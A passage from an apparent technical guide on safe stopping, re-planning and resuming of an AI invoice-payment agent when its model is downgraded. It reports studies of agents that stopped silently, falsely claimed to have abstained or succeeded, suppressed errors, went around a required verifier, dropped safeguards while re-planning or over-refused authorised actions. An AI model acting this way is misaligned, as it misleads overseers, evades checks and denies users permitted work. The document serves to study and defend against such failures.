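Suppose this takes two hours of the clerk's time, or $100, and delays some payments enough to add $150 in late charges. The re-plan then costs $250 before any errors. Let $c$ be the share of the errors missed by the automatic checks that the clerk catches. With $R$ for the $250 and $P_A$ and $P_B$ for the two models' chances of making at least one error, the total extra cost is

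$$R+\left[P_B(1-c)-P_A\right](1-d)L$$

The table compares the options, using a clerk who catches 70% of those errors and one who approves everything without reading it.

| Option | Extra cost if checks catch 80% | Extra cost if checks catch 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with the replacement | $1,255 | $314 |
| Halt until the original returns | $550 | $550 |
| Re-plan, clerk catches 70% of missed errors | $300 | $262 |
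| Re-plan, clerk approves everything | $1,505 | $564 |

With an attentive clerk, re-planning is clearly the best choice if the automatic checks are weak. If the checks are strong, it beats continuing by only $52, which is too little to matter when the inputs are guesses. Once the checks catch more than about 96% of errors, the clerk's review costs more than it saves.

Re-planning is the worst option when the clerk is inattentive. The company pays for the review and accepts the delay, but takes nearly the same risk as if it had continued. At an 80% catch rate, re-planning beats halting only if the clerk finds at least 55% of the missed errors. The operator can test whether the clerk does by putting a few known errors into the queue, with payments switched off for those records.

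### How the assumptions can fail

The formula assumes that errors are independent, but a weak extractor is more likely to repeat the same mistake, for example on every invoice with a certain layout. In an extreme case, there is a 2% chance that all 12 invoices are wrong, and otherwise none are. The average error rate is still 2%, but the chance of at least one error falls from 21.5% to 2%. The formula would make this case look much safer because it counts $L$ only once, however many payments go wrong.

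If each wrong payment costs $40,000, a better estimate of the extra loss is $n(p_B-p_A)(1-d)L$, or $1,440 at an 80% catch rate. This average is the same whether errors are independent or clustered. But if all 12 payments go wrong together and the checks miss them, the company loses $480,000 at once. An operator that couldn't absorb that loss should limit the total paid before the next review, even if the average looks acceptable.

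The error rates are also uncertain. If the operator assumes 2% and the true rate is 10%, the extra loss at an 80% catch rate is about $5,270 instead of $1,255. Continuing at that catch rate is justified only if the replacement's error rate is below about 1.1%. The operator would need about 265 independent replays with no errors to be 95% confident of that. Many small companies won't have that many reconciled invoices of the right kind, so their backup models may never qualify for unsupervised payments.

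The catch rate is the most fragile input. If the checking model is related to the replacement extractor, the two may misread the same invoices. Suppose the checks still catch 95% of the original's errors, but the checker shares 10% of the replacement's errors and misses all of those. The extra loss then rises from $314 to about $1,132. Sharing only 3% of the errors is enough to change the decision from continuing to halting. These shared errors resemble the shared sensor failures that dominate trip calculations in industrial plants, and they are just as hard to estimate in advance.

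Given these uncertainties, the harness shouldn't treat a difference of a few dollars as a reason to continue. A sensible approach is to repeat the calculation with pessimistic but plausible inputs and continue only if the answer stays the same. The formula is probably more useful for finding which number to measure next than for deciding close cases.

### How agents behave when they should stop

An operator could try to avoid all this by telling the agent to stop when something seems wrong. Liu and colleagues tested how well agents do this, using a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs in a single detail, such as a missing parameter, a failed tool or two conflicting records, and the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent that always acts or always refuses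 gets no pairs right.

Across 17 models, agents completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done, but declined only 59.1% of those they should have declined. The tasks came in pairs, one to do and one to decline, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Agents needlessly abstained on at most 19.4% of the tasks they should have done, and probably fewer, because some of them tried to act but missed a required step.

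The two skills didn't improve together. Later Claude and Gemini models abstained more accurately than earlier ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting but worse at abstaining. Switching to a more capable model could therefore make an agent less likely to stop. Claude Opus 4.7 failed to abstain in 21% of the tasks where it should have, and Gemini 3 Flash in 56%, but Gemini 3 Flash also completed more of the tasks it should have done. An operator who tracked only completed jobs would see switching from Opus 4.7 to Gemini 3 Flash as an improvement.

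Agents were no more careful when their actions would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of tasks that involved actions such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of tasks that only asked for information. When the reason to stop appeared during the task, 74% of the agents that failed to abstain had already seen it in a tool's result, so a lack of evidence was not the main problem.

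How an agent fails matters when the harness relies on its reports. In 17.8% of the tasks that called for abstention, the agent withheld the action but never said it was declining. A silent stop leaves the clerk unaware that a batch is waiting. In 2.6%, the agent went ahead and then claimed to have abstained, so a log based on its statements would record a halt that never happened. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

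Each model attempted each task only once. AI wrote the tasks, although three human reviewers rated at least 94% of a sample as well designed. None of the tasks involved switching models. The newest models tested, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are no longer the best available, and current ones may well stop more reliably. But a downgrade may switch the pipeline back to an older model, so these results are more relevant to a fallback than their age suggests.

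Failures to stop also occur outside tests. Al Hasan and Biswas examined 16,586 issues from the public bug trackers of AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work, 326 of which they rated high or critical. Agents that couldn't complete a task often changed the environment, suppressed errors or claimed success without evidence, when they should have halted. The reports come from users who had something to complain about, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

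### The argument for informed abstention

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian argue that agents proceed too readily, a tendency they call *compliance bias*, because people reward them for it. Human raters, whose preferences shape a model's training, tend to favour confident answers that complete the task. Benchmarks often reinforce this. In one database test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checked. Some graders of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Companies track completion rates, so an agent that asks a necessary question can look worse than one that guesses.

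Their remedy is to treat informed abstention, in which the agent pauses, names what is missing and tries to recover, as part of doing the job well. Three kinds of gap should trigger it. A *specification gap* is a missing input, such as an invoice with no currency. A *verification gap* is a fact the agent can't confirm, such as whether the last payment succeeded. An *authority gap* is a commitment that nobody has approved. In that case, the agent should describe the specific action and ask for approval.

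Under this scheme, an unlabelled or unqualified swap is a verification gap, since the harness can no longer confirm that the extractor is the one the company tested. It may also create an authority gap, because a manager who allowed the pipeline to pay invoices up to $50,000 approved it with a particular extractor and might not have given a weaker one the same limit.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested the idea on seven models in 144 simulated situations involving personnel records and computer infrastructure. The right choice was to pause in 120 of them, where something was missing, and to act in the other 24, where the user had supplied what was needed. They compared agents with no policy, agents with written instructions to pause, and agents whose harness checked each tool call before running it. The table shows some of the results for the last two.

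| Model | Hazardous actions blocked, instructions | Hazardous actions blocked, harness | Authorised actions completed, instructions | Authorised actions completed, harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 90.0% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.8% | 90.0% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.7% | 90.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.3% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 75.0% |

Without any policy, GPT-4o completed 19 of the 24 authorised actions. With written instructions to pause, it completed one, because it kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. The same instructions raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's total from 11 to 15.

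The results don't fully support the idea that agents tend to proceed. With no policy, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 7 of the 24 authorised actions, which looks more like excessive caution. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian count this as a second form of compliance bias, but it seems clearer to call both forms poor calibration. Each authorised situation accounts for about four percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

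### Why the harness should hold the decision

The effect of the written instructions depended heavily on the model, as it did for the warnings that Dip and colleagues tested, so switching models could undo it. The harness checks were much more consistent. Across all seven models, they blocked 87.5% to 90.8% of the hazardous actions, while 75% to 91.7% of the authorised ones went ahead.

Asking a replacement to judge its own fitness also creates a conflict. If the weaker extractor could reliably recognise the invoices it misreads, it would misread fewer of them. The harness sits outside the conversation, so text hidden in an invoice can't override a block.

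Code can't make every judgement, however. It can detect a missing currency, but it can't easily determine whether "go ahead with the usual ones" authorises a particular payment. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian assigned such judgements to a separate model, GPT-4o, which received the conversation but not the planner's reasoning. This separation makes it harder for one message to mislead both models. But the guard is then also a component model that the provider can change. If the harness detects that the guard has been swapped, it should treat this as the loss of a check.

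Someone also has to write a policy for every tool, including the fields it needs and whether it requires approval. This is easy enough for an invoice pipeline with perhaps a dozen tools, but Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian acknowledge that it becomes a serious burden with hundreds. An operator with that many could first write policies for the tools that move money, delete data or send messages outside the company, and block the others while a replacement is in use.

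The agent can still help spot trouble. The harness should accept any request from the agent to halt, because an unnecessary halt does limited harm in a pipeline with a safe stopping place. It should not accept the agent's assurance that a halt is unnecessary.

### Microsoft's draft code

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct that would put a similar rule into its own MAI models. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the code's aim as keeping meaningful human control over the development of superintelligence.

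Several rules in Microsoft's draft AI code of conduct would apply to an agent pipeline. According to Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, models must work strictly within the bounds that operators set, and may not expand their own goals or resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Any subagent must work under limits at least as strict and must also obey shutdown instructions. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

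That last rule addresses what Opus 4.7 did when it found another way past a required verifier. If a harness blocks the payment tool, a model that follows the code won't look for a different tool that also moves money. The rule is absolute, so the model doesn't weigh the value of the finished task against the breach. This makes practical sense because a model allowed to break a rule when the benefits seem large enough has to estimate those benefits, and the operator can't trust a degraded model's estimate.

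But the code can't replace a stopping rule in the harness. A weaker extractor that returns a subtotal breaks no rule, and nothing prompts it to fail the task. An operator's fallback model may also come from another company, whose models the code doesn't cover. And Microsoft was not yet using the draft for training when it published it, so nobody has yet measured how well a model follows it. Microsoft opened a six-week consultation and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

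### When delay harms people

Failing a task rather than taking a risk works best if somebody can finish the task later. Suppose a similar pipeline pays emergency housing grants instead of suppliers. Overpaying a grant by $100 costs the agency $100, but paying it two weeks late may lead to a family's eviction, which a later payment can't reverse. Waiting now causes the irreversible harm, so the forced halts are much less justified.

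The threshold formula can also mislead here because it subtracts one party's losses from another's. The agency bears most of the loss from an overpayment, while the family bears nearly all the harm from a delay. If the agency counts only its own losses in $H$, halting will seem to do little harm. If it also counts the family's, it has to put a dollar value on an eviction, and the result will depend mostly on that value.

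The case for continuing is therefore strong when a delay would cause serious harm soon and a wrong action would cause less harm or be easier to correct. That doesn't justify letting an unqualified model do the whole job. The agency could repeat last month's payment for families whose circumstances haven't changed, and correct any difference later. It could pay new applicants a fixed emergency amount and send the rest of each claim to its staff. Both plans limit the size of an error without making anyone wait for the original model.

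This exception is easy to abuse, since almost any team can find someone a delay would inconvenience. Staff should decide beforehand which jobs qualify, and record who a delay would harm, how badly and after how many hours. A grant payment, for example, might safely wait until the next morning. The harness can then halt first and switch to the emergency plan before the delay causes harm.

Some jobs have neither a safe place to stop nor a replacement that can continue safely. Running the desalination plants in *The Law of Stop* would be such a job if no trained staff could take over from the agent. Once the model is unavailable, every option for such a job is bad. The operator therefore has to ask about safe stopping places before the job begins, and should not give the job to an agent until a qualified fallback or a human crew is ready.

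## Stopping, re-planning and resuming without leaving work half done

Before the harness halts, it has to bring the invoice batch to a state that is safe to leave it in. Something is often still in progress, such as a payment request that the bank hasn't answered. The harness also has to record enough information for a person or another model to resume the batch later.

### Bringing the pipeline to a halt

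The harness first blocks new actions, then lets the current one reach a known boundary.

The block should be a switch at the payment tool that the harness checks immediately before each payment. If the harness checks it only when the planner draws up a payment list, the payments already on the list will still go out. Subagents need to go through the same switch. Temporal's *Workflow Pause* explains that the pause command in the company's software for running long jobs stops one job but not the child jobs it has started.

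After a pause, Temporal's software starts no new steps but lets running ones finish, and it logs who paused the job and why. It doesn't show when the last running step has ended, so a harness built on it should keep its own count of payments still awaiting a response. The software has no automatic pause, so a person has to issue the command, and the operator still needs a block in the harness for a swap at 3 a.m.

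LangGraph, a framework for building agents, has a similar command that software can trigger. According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, the command lets the current steps finish, then saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the task's state from which the job can resume. If a step is retrying a failed call, all its remaining retries run first. For a payment tool, that could mean several more attempts after the decision to halt, so the harness should check the switch before each attempt.

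If a payment has already gone out, the harness should wait for the bank's response and record it in the ledger before stopping.

The harness should save the exact payment request, along with the name of the model that read the invoice, before sending the request. If it sends the request first and crashes before saving, it will have no record that a payment may have gone out.

### Why killing the process isn't a safe halt

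Killing the program stops the harness, but the bank can still process a payment the program has already sent. Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes the basic problem, in which a step succeeds but the machine running it crashes before reporting the result. The software finds no record of success and runs the step again. If the step pays a supplier, the supplier gets paid twice.

A step may keep running after its job is stopped. Temporal can *terminate* a job, which closes it at once without running any clean-up code. But steps already running on the operator's own machines carry on, according to an answer on the company's forum, *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?* Temporal can also *cancel* a job, which gives the operator's code a chance to undo or finish things first. A cancellation reaches a long-running step only if the step sends heartbeats, regular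 signals that it is still working, according to Temporal's *Cancellation and termination*. Without them, the step runs to the end. That suits a single payment, but a step that deletes 10,000 files should have heartbeats and points where it can stop.

Killing the process still makes sense if an agent is doing damage and the block has failed. The operator should also revoke the agent's access at the bank and treat the outcome of every recent unconfirmed payment as unknown.

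### What agent frameworks save

Several frameworks offer *durable execution*, which saves a job's progress so that it can continue after a crash. They differ in how they treat a step that was running when the crash happened. The table draws on LangChain's and Temporal's documentation, AWS's *Idempotency and retries*, LlamaIndex's *durable workflows* and Mistral AI's workflow documentation.

| Framework | After a crash in the middle of a step |
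|---|---|
| LangChain's LangGraph | Restarts from the beginning of the step, but reuses the saved results of any smaller tasks inside it |
| Temporal | Runs the step again if it has no record that the step finished |
| AWS | Runs the step again by default; can raise an error instead |
| LlamaIndex | Runs the step again from the top, provided the operator's code saved the state during the run |
| Mistral AI | Runs the step again, possibly after some of its effects have already happened |

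All five repeat the interrupted step by default, which is fine for reading a PDF but dangerous for sending money. AWS recommends its other setting, with no retries, for charging a payment card. It says this combination guarantees that the step runs exactly once, but *at most* once would be more accurate, since the crash could have come before the charge went out. The operator gets an error instead of a possible double payment, and still has to find out whether the charge went through.

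LangGraph's settings also affect how much progress a crash can lose. In its fastest mode, it saves nothing until the run ends or pauses. In its middle mode, it saves each step while the next one is running, so a crash can lose a checkpoint. Only the slowest mode saves every step before starting the next one, and an agent that pays invoices should use that mode.

Even a perfect checkpoint doesn't prevent two copies of an agent from running at once. *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* (van Dongen, 2026) describes a process that everyone assumes has stopped, but that later resumes and keeps writing alongside its replacement. Van Dongen's company sells a rival to these frameworks, so she has reason to stress their gaps, but this one is worth closing. The harness can number each run higher than the last, and the payment tool can reject requests from any run but the newest.

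### When nobody knows whether a payment went out

Suppose the harness sends a payment request and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, it may still be waiting in a queue, or the bank may have paid but its reply was lost. The harness gets the same timeout in all three cases.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested whether agents repeat actions they have already completed, using simulated services for billing, email and other office work. The study ran 25,930 trials with nine models and counted a duplicate even if the agent later reversed it. When an action had gone through but the response was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in 0.5% of trials, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models repeated it in 18%. Switching to a weaker model when a pipeline is already in trouble therefore makes double payments more likely.

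When the request was still in flight, checking stopped working, and even the strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of trials. Better models can't solve this. Li's proof compares two situations after a timeout at time $t_0$. In one, the request is lost. In the other, the service will carry it out at $t_0+\delta$. Suppose the agent always gets a lost payment made within a time $T$, which means sending it again. Let $\lambda$ be the delay before a payment shows up in the service's records. If

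$$\delta > T+\lambda$$

then everything the agent can see is the same in both situations until after it has sent the second request. It therefore sends one in both, and in the second situation the supplier gets two payments.

Waiting helps only if the service guarantees a maximum delay, $\Delta$. The harness can then check at $t_0+\Delta+\lambda$. If the bank carries out or drops every request within 10 minutes ($\Delta$), and its list of payments is never more than 2 minutes behind ($\lambda$), a check after 12 minutes will show whether the payment was made. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

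The better remedy is an *idempotency key*, a label that identifies one intended action. The service carries out the first request with a given key and answers any repeat with the original result, so it doesn't matter which copy arrives first. When Li changed the simulated services so that every such action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of trials and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In every remaining case, the agent had left the key off its first attempt or changed it when retrying. When the harness attached the keys instead, 99% of the tasks ended with every action done exactly once.

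The choice of key matters more when the model can change. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its contents and a block of time. If a replacement extractor reads $8,450 where the first one read $8,400, the key changes and the bank treats the request as a new payment. A retry in the next block of time also gets a new key. It would be safer for the harness to number each PDF when it arrives, build the key from that number, and save the key with the request. On a retry, the harness should resend the saved request without asking a model to write it again.

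However, keys expire. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* tells users of the payment company's older API to retry with the same key and the same details for at most 24 hours. After that, Stripe may have deleted the key, and a repeat could create a second payment. The harness should resolve any payment whose outcome is unknown as soon as it halts. During a suspension as long as Claude Fable 5's, every key could expire well before the model returned.

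For each unknown payment, the harness can follow these steps:

1. Mark the invoice as unknown, and block every other way of paying it, including by hand.
2. Look for the payment in the bank's records. If it is there, enter it in the ledger and stop.
3. If it isn't there, the service accepts keys and the company still wants to pay that amount, resend the saved request with the same key.
4. If the service doesn't accept keys, wait until the last moment at which the payment could appear, then look again.
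5. If there is no such limit, or the key has expired, have the clerk ask the bank. Don't send anything.

The condition in step 3 matters because resending won't create a duplicate payment, but it may complete one that never went out the first time. If the suspect extractor supplied the amount, the harness should check the amount against the invoice before resending. If Stripe answered the first request with a general server error, resending with the same key returns the same stored error, so the operator has to look up the payment.

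More elaborate planning doesn't seem to add much to rules like these. In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a planner that compares querying, waiting, retrying, undoing and handing over to a person. It safely completed 28 of 37 test cases, as did each of three simpler methods. The planner's advice did help two locally run language models, which completed 30 of 58 cases when given a recommended next step and 9 when given only the evidence. But Zhu and colleagues didn't test whether advice from a simple rule would have helped as much.

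The agent's own account can't replace any of this. In Li's trials, agents reported that the task was complete in 90% of the cases where they had duplicated something.

### Undoing finished steps

A halt can also leave a job with some steps finished and others not started. The classic treatment is by Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*. They split a long database job into steps $T_1$ to $T_n$ and give each step a *compensating transaction* $C_i$ that undoes it. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

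$$T_1,\dots,T_n \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1,\dots,T_j,\;C_j,\dots,C_1$$

Either the whole job finishes, or the system undoes the completed steps in reverse order. It undoes a step by reversing that step's effect on the current data, not by restoring an old copy. To cancel an airline seat, for example, the system subtracts one from the current number of bookings, because restoring the earlier number would erase bookings that other customers had made since.

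Suppose the harness pays an invoice by setting the money aside in the ledger, sending it, and marking the invoice as paid. If it halts after the first step, it can release the money. If it halts after the second, it could ask for the money back, but finishing the third step is far easier. Garcia-Molina and Salem call undoing the completed steps backward recovery and finishing the remaining ones forward recovery. A sensible plan puts the action that is hardest to undo as late as possible, and follows it only with steps that the harness can safely repeat.

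They also recommend recording money in transit in the database, so that an audit run partway through the job can find it. For invoices, a ledger entry marked "sent, not confirmed" does this and also shows the clerk where to look after a crash.

Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest compensating for an issued cheque by stopping it at the bank, but acknowledge that nobody can undo firing a missile. A compensating step can also fail, and they would then have a person repair it, which they call inelegant but practical. If an agent's payment times out and its refund request does too, the outcomes of both are unknown. The harness should therefore never try to reverse a payment until it knows that the payment went through.

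Someone also has to choose the compensating step. *SagaLLM* (2025) applies the method to groups of agents and saves each step's inputs, outputs and reasoning, so that the system can undo a step even after the agent that took it has gone, for example because a provider has withdrawn the model. But SagaLLM relies on a language model to work out how to undo each action, which *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises because the model may invent a compensating step. If a pipeline has only a dozen tools, staff can write the compensating steps themselves. Ready-made options are scarce, and the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offered any way to roll back changes.

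### Keeping the protections in a new plan

If the company re-plans instead of waiting, it has to sort the remaining work into what the replacement may do, what must wait, and what somebody must check again. For the weaker extractor, the result might look like this:

| Work | Under the new plan |
|---|---|
| Reading fixed-layout invoices | The replacement may do it |
| Reading scanned or handwritten invoices | Waits for the clerk or the original model |
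| Records the replacement wrote before the harness noticed | Check again against the PDF |
| Records the original model wrote | Keep |
| Sending payments | Waits for the clerk to release each one |
| Changing a supplier's bank details | Waits for the original model and a person's approval |

An agent can easily drop a safeguard when it re-plans. If the old plan checked the purchase order before paying, the check may exist only as a step in that plan, and a planner looking for another way to finish may leave it out. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Detour Is the Danger* that agents recovering from a failed protective step sometimes go ahead without it.

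Their remedy, a system called ARGUS, attaches each protection to the action. Every upload requires a file scan and an authorisation, whichever tool performs it and whatever steps led to it. For invoices, every tool that can move money would require a purchase-order match and an approval. If the matching service fails, the planner may look for another way to make the comparison, but it can't skip the comparison by switching payment tools.

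In ARGUS, calling the right tool is not enough to establish that a safeguard is in place. A scan counts only for the file's exact contents and destination, so editing the file afterwards invalidates the scan. The order of steps also matters, because a backup preserves the original file only if the agent makes it before changing the file.

The harness then checks again when the agent acts. In one payment test, a fee rose from 20 to 21, still within the permitted limit, and ARGUS required a new approval because the old one covered a different payment. In other tests, someone's authority had expired or changed after the agent made its plan. A version that didn't recheck authority let all 112 of these actions through, while a version that rechecked it rejected them all. These tests followed scripts, so they show that the gate works but not how well an agent would plan around it. The gate also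 protects only the tools connected to it.

Blocking unsafe actions can leave the job unfinished. When the usual safeguard was unavailable and the harness only blocked the unsafe action, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks. When the harness also gave the agent a description of what was missing and how to provide it, the model safely completed 21 of 33. The gain varied between models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro needed hardly any help. A weak replacement model will probably benefit most, so the harness should report the missing condition whenever it blocks a payment.

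### When to resume

The return of the original model isn't enough reason to resume. Before lifting the block, the harness or the clerk should confirm that:

- responses name the original model, and it reads a set of test invoices correctly;
- no payment has an unknown outcome;
- the harness's log, the ledger and the bank's records agree;
- approvals still cover the amounts and dates that the agent is about to use;
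- the tools and instructions are the same as before the halt, or somebody has tested the changes.

A short test catches only a badly degraded model. A model that misreads 2% of invoices would still read 50 in a row correctly about 36% of the time.

The last condition matters more after a long halt. Van Dongen gives the example of a tool that scores fraud risk from 0 to 10. While an agent is waiting, engineers change the scale to run from 0 to 100, so a score of 10 now means that a payment is probably safe. When the agent resumes, it could read a new 10 as the worst possible score, or an old 10 in its saved history as probably safe, without triggering an error.

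Temporal's timers also keep running during a pause, and any that expire take effect when the job resumes. An agent that resumes after two weeks might immediately send overdue reminders, including some for invoices that the clerk has paid by hand. Somebody should review the waiting actions before lifting the block.

If the original model is only intermittently available, the pipeline should not switch back every time it returns. Each switch requires another handover of the history and creates another chance for the models to build on each other's mistakes. It seems best to make returning to the original model much harder than leaving it. One unexpected model name is enough to block payments, while a return might require an hour of correct test results and happen only between batches. The company then spends longer on the reduced plan than necessary, which is acceptable if that plan is safe.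 After a second switch in a day, the pipeline could stay on the reduced plan until a person decides otherwise.

Work from the degraded period should be reviewed, and it can be identified by the model's name on each record. Changes to bank details come first because they can misdirect every later payment. The original extractor can then reread all the PDFs that the weaker one handled and send any disagreements to the clerk, starting with the largest payments. Rereading costs little, and a company has a better chance of recovering an overpayment after two days than after two months. The clerk should also check a sample of the records on which the models agree, since both may have misread the same invoice.

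Restarting many agents at once can cause a new outage. Suppose 200 halted agents each have to resend a history of 100,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), and the provider allows 2 million tokens a minute. Only 20 agents can make their first request each minute, so restarting all 200 takes at least 10 minutes, and longer if they do any other work in that time. The operator could restart two or three agents first, check their results, then release the rest in groups, ordered by due date and with random delays. If a clerk has to approve the payments, the groups should be no larger than the clerk can handle, or the queue will grow as it did for Waymo's remote staff.

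### What the clerk needs to know

A message that reads "Agent stopped: model mismatch" is accurate and nearly useless. The clerk needs to know what has happened to the money, what is still uncertain, how long the work can wait and what to decide. For the invoice batch, a good message might be:

> Invoice payments stopped at 14:12 on Tuesday because the provider replaced the model that reads invoices. The agent has paid 43 of 80 invoices. The replacement model read the last three of those, so please check them first. We don't yet know whether the $8,400 payment for invoice 2071 went out, so please don't pay it by hand. The bank's records should show whether it did by 14:24. The agent has read but not paid 12 other invoices, and has not opened the remaining 24. The first late charge falls at 17:00 on Thursday. By noon on Wednesday, please choose whether to wait for the original model or start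 the reduced plan. If you don't reply, payments will stay blocked and this message will go to the finance manager.

The warning about invoice 2071 is there because a clerk trying to help could easily cause the double payment that the harness has avoided. Ordinary code should fill in the figures from the log and the bank's records, since a model might write an account that reads more smoothly but is wrong.

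Temporal has a standard pattern for unanswered requests, in which the job waits for a reviewer and passes the request to a backup when a timer runs out. The operator can set the timer by working backwards. If the reduced plan takes two hours of the clerk's time, it has to start by 15:00 on Thursday to avoid the late charge. A deadline of noon on Wednesday leaves the finance manager just over a day. The harness should never treat silence as permission to pay, and it can start an emergency plan without an answer only if staff approved that plan beforehand.

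Too many messages are also a problem. Suppose a company receives 2,000 invoices a month, a check wrongly rejects 1% of good records, and every rejection halts the batch. That makes about 20 false alarms a month. If a real downgrade happens every two months, 40 of every 41 halts are false alarms. After 40 of these, a clerk will reasonably doubt the next one, and a manager may well turn the rule off to get the invoices paid. Knight Capital's staff likewise overlooked the emails that could have warned them.

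A narrower response avoids most of this. The harness can hold a single rejected invoice, carry on with the others, and halt the batch only if at least 3 records in a group of 20 fail. If errors are independent, a 1% false alarm rate would then cause a spurious halt about once every ten months. If a weaker extractor made 20% of records fail, the rule would catch it within the first group about 79% of the time. The harness would hold each failed record either way. An unexpected model name should still block payments at once, because it is a much clearer sign of trouble than one bad record.

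Staff will sometimes need to override a halt, and they will work around it if there is no approved way to do so. An override should record who approved it, cover one batch, and expire when that batch ends. The harness should log how much delay and expense the halt caused and whether it found a real problem, so that the company can adjust a rule that keeps halting the pipeline needlessly before somebody switches it off.

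## Testing the stopping rule before it is needed

A stopping rule runs only when something goes wrong, so a bug in it can go unnoticed for months, as in other rarely used fallbacks. The operator can find such bugs earlier by deliberately causing failures, using copies of old batches and a simulated payment tool. A handoff regression measures how well a replacement model works, but the operator also needs to know whether the harness makes the right choice when the replacement arrives.

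### A grid of faults

Testers can conveniently cause the faults with a proxy, a small program between the harness and the provider that can delay, change or redirect their messages. The harness then runs its ordinary code and receives no signal that it is being tested. The table lists five faults and how the invoice pipeline should respond to each, assuming the replacement isn't qualified.

| Fault | What the proxy does | Correct response |
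|---|---|---|
| Labelled swap | Sends the request to a weaker model and leaves that model's name in the response | Block payments at once |
| Unlabelled swap | Does the same, but puts the original model's name in the response | Hold each record that fails a check; halt the batch if several fail |
| Rate limit | Returns an error for a few minutes, then recovers | Wait and retry |
| Slow response | Holds the answer back for longer than usual | Wait up to a set limit, then treat the call as failed |
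| Withdrawal | Returns an error on every call until the test ends | Stop retrying, save the state and tell the clerk |

The operator should cause each fault on the first invoice, halfway through the batch, near the end, and just before a payment, which makes 20 combinations of fault and timing. An early fault leaves the most work for the replacement, while a fault just before a payment gives the harness the least time to react.

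The operator should also write down the correct response to each fault before the first run, since it is easy to decide afterwards that whatever the harness did was reasonable. An outside assessor can then judge the results against that list and add a few faults that the builder didn't know about. Some batches should go through the proxy with no fault, to count spurious stops and check that the proxy isn't causing problems itself.

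Some of the tools already exist. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents one that adds delays and rate-limit errors at the model call and marks them in the log. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) describes another, AgentChaos, which changes the responses from the model's API.

When testing the unlabelled swap, the operator should also plant some wrong amounts, such as subtotals in place of totals. Otherwise, a slightly weaker replacement may read a whole test batch correctly, leaving no errors for the checks to detect.

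### What to record

For each run, the operator needs to know whether and when the harness detected the fault, how it responded, which payments took effect, and how long the pipeline took to return to safe operation. The list of payments should come from the simulated bank, because the harness's log may itself be wrong.

In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) kept a separate record of this kind while testing software that runs agents' tool calls. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, the full version never carried out an action twice, while three simpler versions each did so in 117 trials. Xu then removed the step that checks the outside system's records after a crash. There were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software could not determine whether the action had happened. A test that counted only duplicates would have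 passed this version, even though it could not safely resume.

The operator should therefore also kill the harness just before the bank acts, and again just after, but before the harness records the payment. Xu's study used one machine, a simulated target and prerecorded model responses, so its results apply to that software, not to agents in general. The full version of the protection was also slow, handling about a seventh as many actions in a given time as the simplest one, though a company that pays a few thousand invoices a month would hardly notice.

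The log should also confirm that the fault occurred. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 55 of the 450 runs that were supposed to have a fault never had one, about half of them because the agent didn't call any tool. Excluding the 55 runs raised the measured drop in quality from 60% to 67%. In a test of a stopping rule, runs like these would count as successes even though the harness had no fault to handle.

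### Agents that keep trying

Iannillo and colleagues studied faults in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They based their mix of faults on 57,240 public discussion threads from 1,774 software projects. The mix included error messages, wrong values, long delays and calls that never returned. About 91% of the faults were permanent, meaning they recurred on every call. People probably report lasting faults more often than brief ones, so the researchers treat the mix as a stress test.

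The experiment used 25 tasks, three agent frameworks and two of OpenAI's open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Each combination ran three times without the proxy, three times with the proxy doing nothing, and three times with faults, for a total of 1,350 runs. A language model scored the results out of 10.

With faults, the average score fell from 8.08 to 3.23, but the share of runs that finished fell only from 98% to 93%. An operator who tracked only the completion rate would have missed most of the damage.

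The larger model was no more fault-tolerant than the smaller one. It kept about the same share of its normal score and finished slightly fewer runs (91.1% against 95.6%), though the gap could be due to chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage for either model. The two also scored about equally well without faults, so the experiment is a weak test of whether a much more capable model would handle faults better. Both are well behind the best models of late 2026. Still, an operator has no good reason to assume that a bigger model makes a stopping rule unnecessary.

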